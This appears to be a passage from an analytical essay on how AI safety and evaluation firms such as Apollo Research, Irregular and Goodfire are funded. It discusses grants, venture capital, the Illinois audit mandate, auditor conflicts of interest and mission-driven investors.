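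Irregular attacks AI models to test them, and builds defenses. It started in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). In September 2025, Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million. It already had millions of dollars in annual revenue and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), describes the $80 million as combined seed and Series A funding.

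Apollo Research took longer. It began in 2023 as a nonprofit project that tested models for deceptive behavior, and it received a startup grant listed in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) told donors it could still use more funding. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can sell shares but also commits to a public purpose. It said demand for its work was growing fast and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. Investors offered more than it wanted in its seed round, which is paying for a product that monitors AI coding agents.

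Apollo's company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, so the investors didn't get the results of donated money for free. It also reserved board seats for independent directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

Luthien, another nonprofit that chose to become a public benefit corporation, gave more practical reasons. Grants moved more slowly than the market it wanted to influence, it was still waiting for a decision on its tax status, and the accelerator it had joined accepted only for-profit companies. A slow grant process can therefore push a group to change its legal form even if it has enough willing donors.

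### Does early proof bring in investors?

These histories fit Howell's finding that a small Phase I award helps young energy firms attract venture capital. Apollo used grants to build a record of research and testing, and private investors then invested. But nobody has compared Apollo with similar groups that narrowly missed a first grant.

Goodfire also fits the theory less well than Apollo. It raised $7 million about two months after its founding, when it can't have had many results to show. Its investors were probably betting on the team and on a fast-growing industry. If investors will do that, whether a company gets money doesn't depend on early proof.

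Selling something makes it easier for outsiders to judge a company. Unlike a donor to a research group, an investor can see that Anthropic pays for a test and ask whether it would buy another. So once a company has a customer, the gap between what its founders and investors know should shrink.

The investment boom in AI is another explanation. According to *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*, a market-research blog post by New Market Pitch, the median announced investment in an AI safety company rose from $9 million in 2025 to $30 million in early 2026. That could mean money is plentiful, but the median would also rise if small rounds had become harder to raise. Small rounds still happen. In November 2026, the London startup Sequent, whose software searches for mathematical proofs that code obeys safety rules, raised $2.2 million (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead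 investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*).

AI safety companies haven't yet been through a slump in AI investment, when financing risk would be highest. A slump would hurt both their fundraising and their sales, because their largest customers also depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI.

### Why software shortens the middle stage

Several reasons for a long valley of death don't apply to software. Apollo could start with a few researchers and work for one developer at a time, so it didn't need a factory or any other large investment to get from its first result to its first sale. It also didn't need to raise several rounds before anyone could use its work, which reduces financing risk. Venture capital funds can wait for software more easily than for a new kind of power plant.

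The work still isn't cheap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators have a fraction of developers' computing power and staff, and usually get only days or weeks for a test. They also need access to models and documents that only the developer can give, whereas an energy startup can rent a laboratory.

Companies that sell AI evaluations also have to keep developing them. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A company that spends $2 million on a test may have to spend much of that again when the next generation of models makes the test too easy. Because this cost recurs, one-off growth capital won't solve the problem unless customers pay enough to cover the updates.

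### Finding enough customers

Finding a first customer doesn't seem to have been the hardest step for the best-known companies. Irregular had revenue before it announced any investment. Alice, which also attacks models to find their weaknesses, has Anthropic, Google and Cohere as customers and raised $140 million in August 2026 (Dina, 2026, in *Schwartz*). Developers have been willing to work with small outside groups because few others have the skills.

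The harder step is probably growing beyond the developers as customers. Suppose six leading developers each spend $10 million a year on outside evaluations. The whole market would then be $60 million a year, and Goodfire's valuation is more than 20 times that. Investors at that price must expect the company to sell something else or reach many more customers.

The companies are already moving in that direction. Apollo plans to sell its monitoring tools first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, then to a broader market. Goodfire has begun using interpretability to shape models during training. Longterm Wiki reports a debate among AI safety researchers about whether this would make interpretability less useful as an independent check, since training a model to look right on the inside may hide what is wrong with it. Companies like these could get through the middle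 stage by doing less of the work their first donors cared about.

### Who pays when the public benefits?

A made-up example shows why the market supports some products better than others. Suppose an AI model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and its developer would bear only $5 billion of that. An evaluation that led to fixes and halved the risk would be worth $25 million a year to everyone together, but only $2.5 million of that would go to the developer, so the seller could capture at most 10% of the value. If the evaluation cost $4 million, it would be worth doing, but the developer would refuse to pay for it.

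Now suppose a business expects its coding agents to cause $1 million in damage a year and expects to bear $800,000 of it. A monitor that halves the damage is worth $500,000 a year in total and $400,000 to the business. The seller could charge up to $400,000 a year, or 80% of the total value, so ordinary investors have good reason to fund the monitor's development.

Applying the same reasoning to the main products gives a rough guide. The last column is an inference, not a record of who has paid:

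| Product | Usual buyer | Who gains most | Likely source of growth money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents | Businesses that use agents | The buyer | Venture capital |
| Security testing | AI developers | The developer and its users | Venture capital |
| Interpretability tools | AI developers and other model builders | The buyer if they improve a model, the public if they expose a danger | Venture capital, mostly for the first use |
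| Evaluations for catastrophic risk | AI developers | The public | Donors or governments |
| Audits of safety promises | AI developers | The public | Depends on what the law requires |

The available evidence on funding is mostly consistent with this. Brundage and colleagues report that organizations that assess AI generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Apollo raised private money for its product but expects donors to keep paying for its governance work and some of its research.

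Developers do buy some evaluations for catastrophic risk, either to help their reputation or because they care about the outcome. But a developer that buys an evaluation to help its reputation wants the report to be favorable as well as accurate. If developers had to pay for all the damage their models caused, or insure against it, an accurate report would be worth much more to them.

### Demand created by law

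A law can create paying customers for work that benefits the public. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. DLA Piper (2026) described it in July as the only AI law in the United States with such a requirement, though federal legislators were also considering one.

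The act creates demand for audits that check whether a developer has followed its safety framework and met the act's other rules. Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer with a weak one could pass. The audit doesn't have to include new tests of a model, so the act may create more work for firms that inspect documents and internal controls than for firms like Irregular.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few candidates to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies of this size, so protecting their reputations may be a stronger reason to comply.

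Some demand is arriving sooner. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord under which each company would hire an "independent external auditor" to assess its internal controls (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to hire the auditors by December 31. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An audit firm that hired 20 people in expectation of this work would be taking a risk, because the companies could drop their pledges.

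The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a different weakness. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers who sign it must get independent evaluations only if they can find qualified assessors. A shortage of assessors therefore reduces the demand that would help new ones grow. Funding assessors to hire and train people might create some of the demand for their services.

Governments can also buy safety work. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* reports that the UK government uses Irregular's framework for assessing risks, but Sequoia invested in Irregular, and the government may not be paying for the framework. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, so it can do many evaluations without hiring a company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI systems only from audited developers. The Air Force's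 open SBIR competitions seemed to help firms by connecting them with a possible customer, and such a rule might do the same for auditors at little direct cost.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) compares this to the position of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors trusted the ratings, which didn't reflect the risk.

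The Illinois act bans payments that depend on an audit's results. It also bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its Goodfire shares, it can't use Goodfire for its Illinois audit. But the act lets developers choose their auditors and doesn't stop them from switching after a harsh report. An auditor that hopes to keep a client for ten years at $3 million a year could lose $27 million in later fees if its first report drives the client away.

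Evaluators may feel the same pressure even if they take no money from a developer, because it can refuse them access to its next model. Evaluators funded by donors face suspicion too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for their close ties to the effective altruism movement, which includes several of the field's main donors.

Auditors' need to protect their reputations should discourage leniency somewhat, since a lenient auditor's approval soon becomes worthless, but the rating agencies had reputations to protect as well. Reputation is a stronger check when outsiders can see enough to catch a bad audit. Illinois requires developers to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, but DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

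Developers have also offered evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit, would get access similar to an employee's and publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's conditions for independence rule out evaluators that own its shares or depend on it financially. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo is sending six evaluators for four months, a large commitment for an organization that Brundage and colleagues estimated had about 15 to 20 staff in January.

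*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a stronger remedy, in which developers would have to pay fees into a common fund and an independent administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Part of the fund would support new evaluators and shared methods, and part would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block. This would help small evaluators through the middle stage by giving them a regular buyer that didn't care whether the results were flattering. But legislators would have to pass a law to make developers pay, and the administrator could make poor choices.

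The same proposal would forbid evaluators from selling advice or fixes to the companies they evaluate. This would remove a conflict of interest, but could take away income that helps young companies grow. Irregular both tests models and helps to defend them, and Apollo sells monitoring tools alongside its evaluations. Companies like these might have to split in two or give up one of their businesses.

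Researchers don't yet know which arrangement works best. Brundage and colleagues list payment by insurers, regulators or business customers, or through an industry levy, as alternatives, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence. Several of these researchers work for organizations that evaluate AI, including Apollo and METR, and would benefit if developers had to buy more audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She also has a commercial interest, because her firm sells accredited AI assessments.

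### Do mission-driven investors wait too long?

Investors who want both safer AI and a return don't seem to be repeating the pioneer gap, because several of them invest early. The Safe AI Fund offers startups $100,000 and help raising their first large round, according to *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*. The money later converts into shares at a price that values the company at no more than $10 million, so the fund gets roughly 1% of the company or more. Ralston, in *Accelerating Safely*, promises founders weekly meetings to help them find customers.

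Other mission-driven investors come in early too. Halcyon has helped to start 20 organizations and runs an investment fund, according to Granted AI. Entrepreneurs First's *2026-Q1 Portfolio News* (2026) reports that the fund joined a $4.2 million pre-seed round for Asymmetric Security, which automates cybersecurity investigations. Metaplanet, Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, backed Sequent's $2.2 million round, and Macroscopic Ventures and Juniper Ventures joined Apollo's seed round. Juniper also invested in Goodfire's $150 million round, so not all of this money goes to young companies.

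Expected returns probably explain the difference from impact investing. A company that sells electricity to poor villages will rarely make an investor rich, but a company that monitors AI agents might. Mission-driven investors can therefore invest early and expect ordinary venture capital to follow.

That also makes it harder to tell whether their money matters. The rounds for Apollo and Asymmetric Security were both oversubscribed, so the companies might have raised the same amount without these investors. Mission-driven investors may still have made a difference at Apollo by accepting its decision to have independent directors, which other investors might have resisted.

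A specialist audit firm would be a better test of mission-driven investors' patience. Suppose it hires ten experts at a cost of $4 million, one year before the first Illinois audits, and then earns a surplus of $500,000 a year. The firm would need eight years to earn back the $4 million, even without interest. Few venture capitalists would want that investment, and donors might think that a company with paying customers doesn't need them. If mission-driven investors also turn it down, AI safety will have its own pioneer gap, among firms that can support themselves but will never grow very large.
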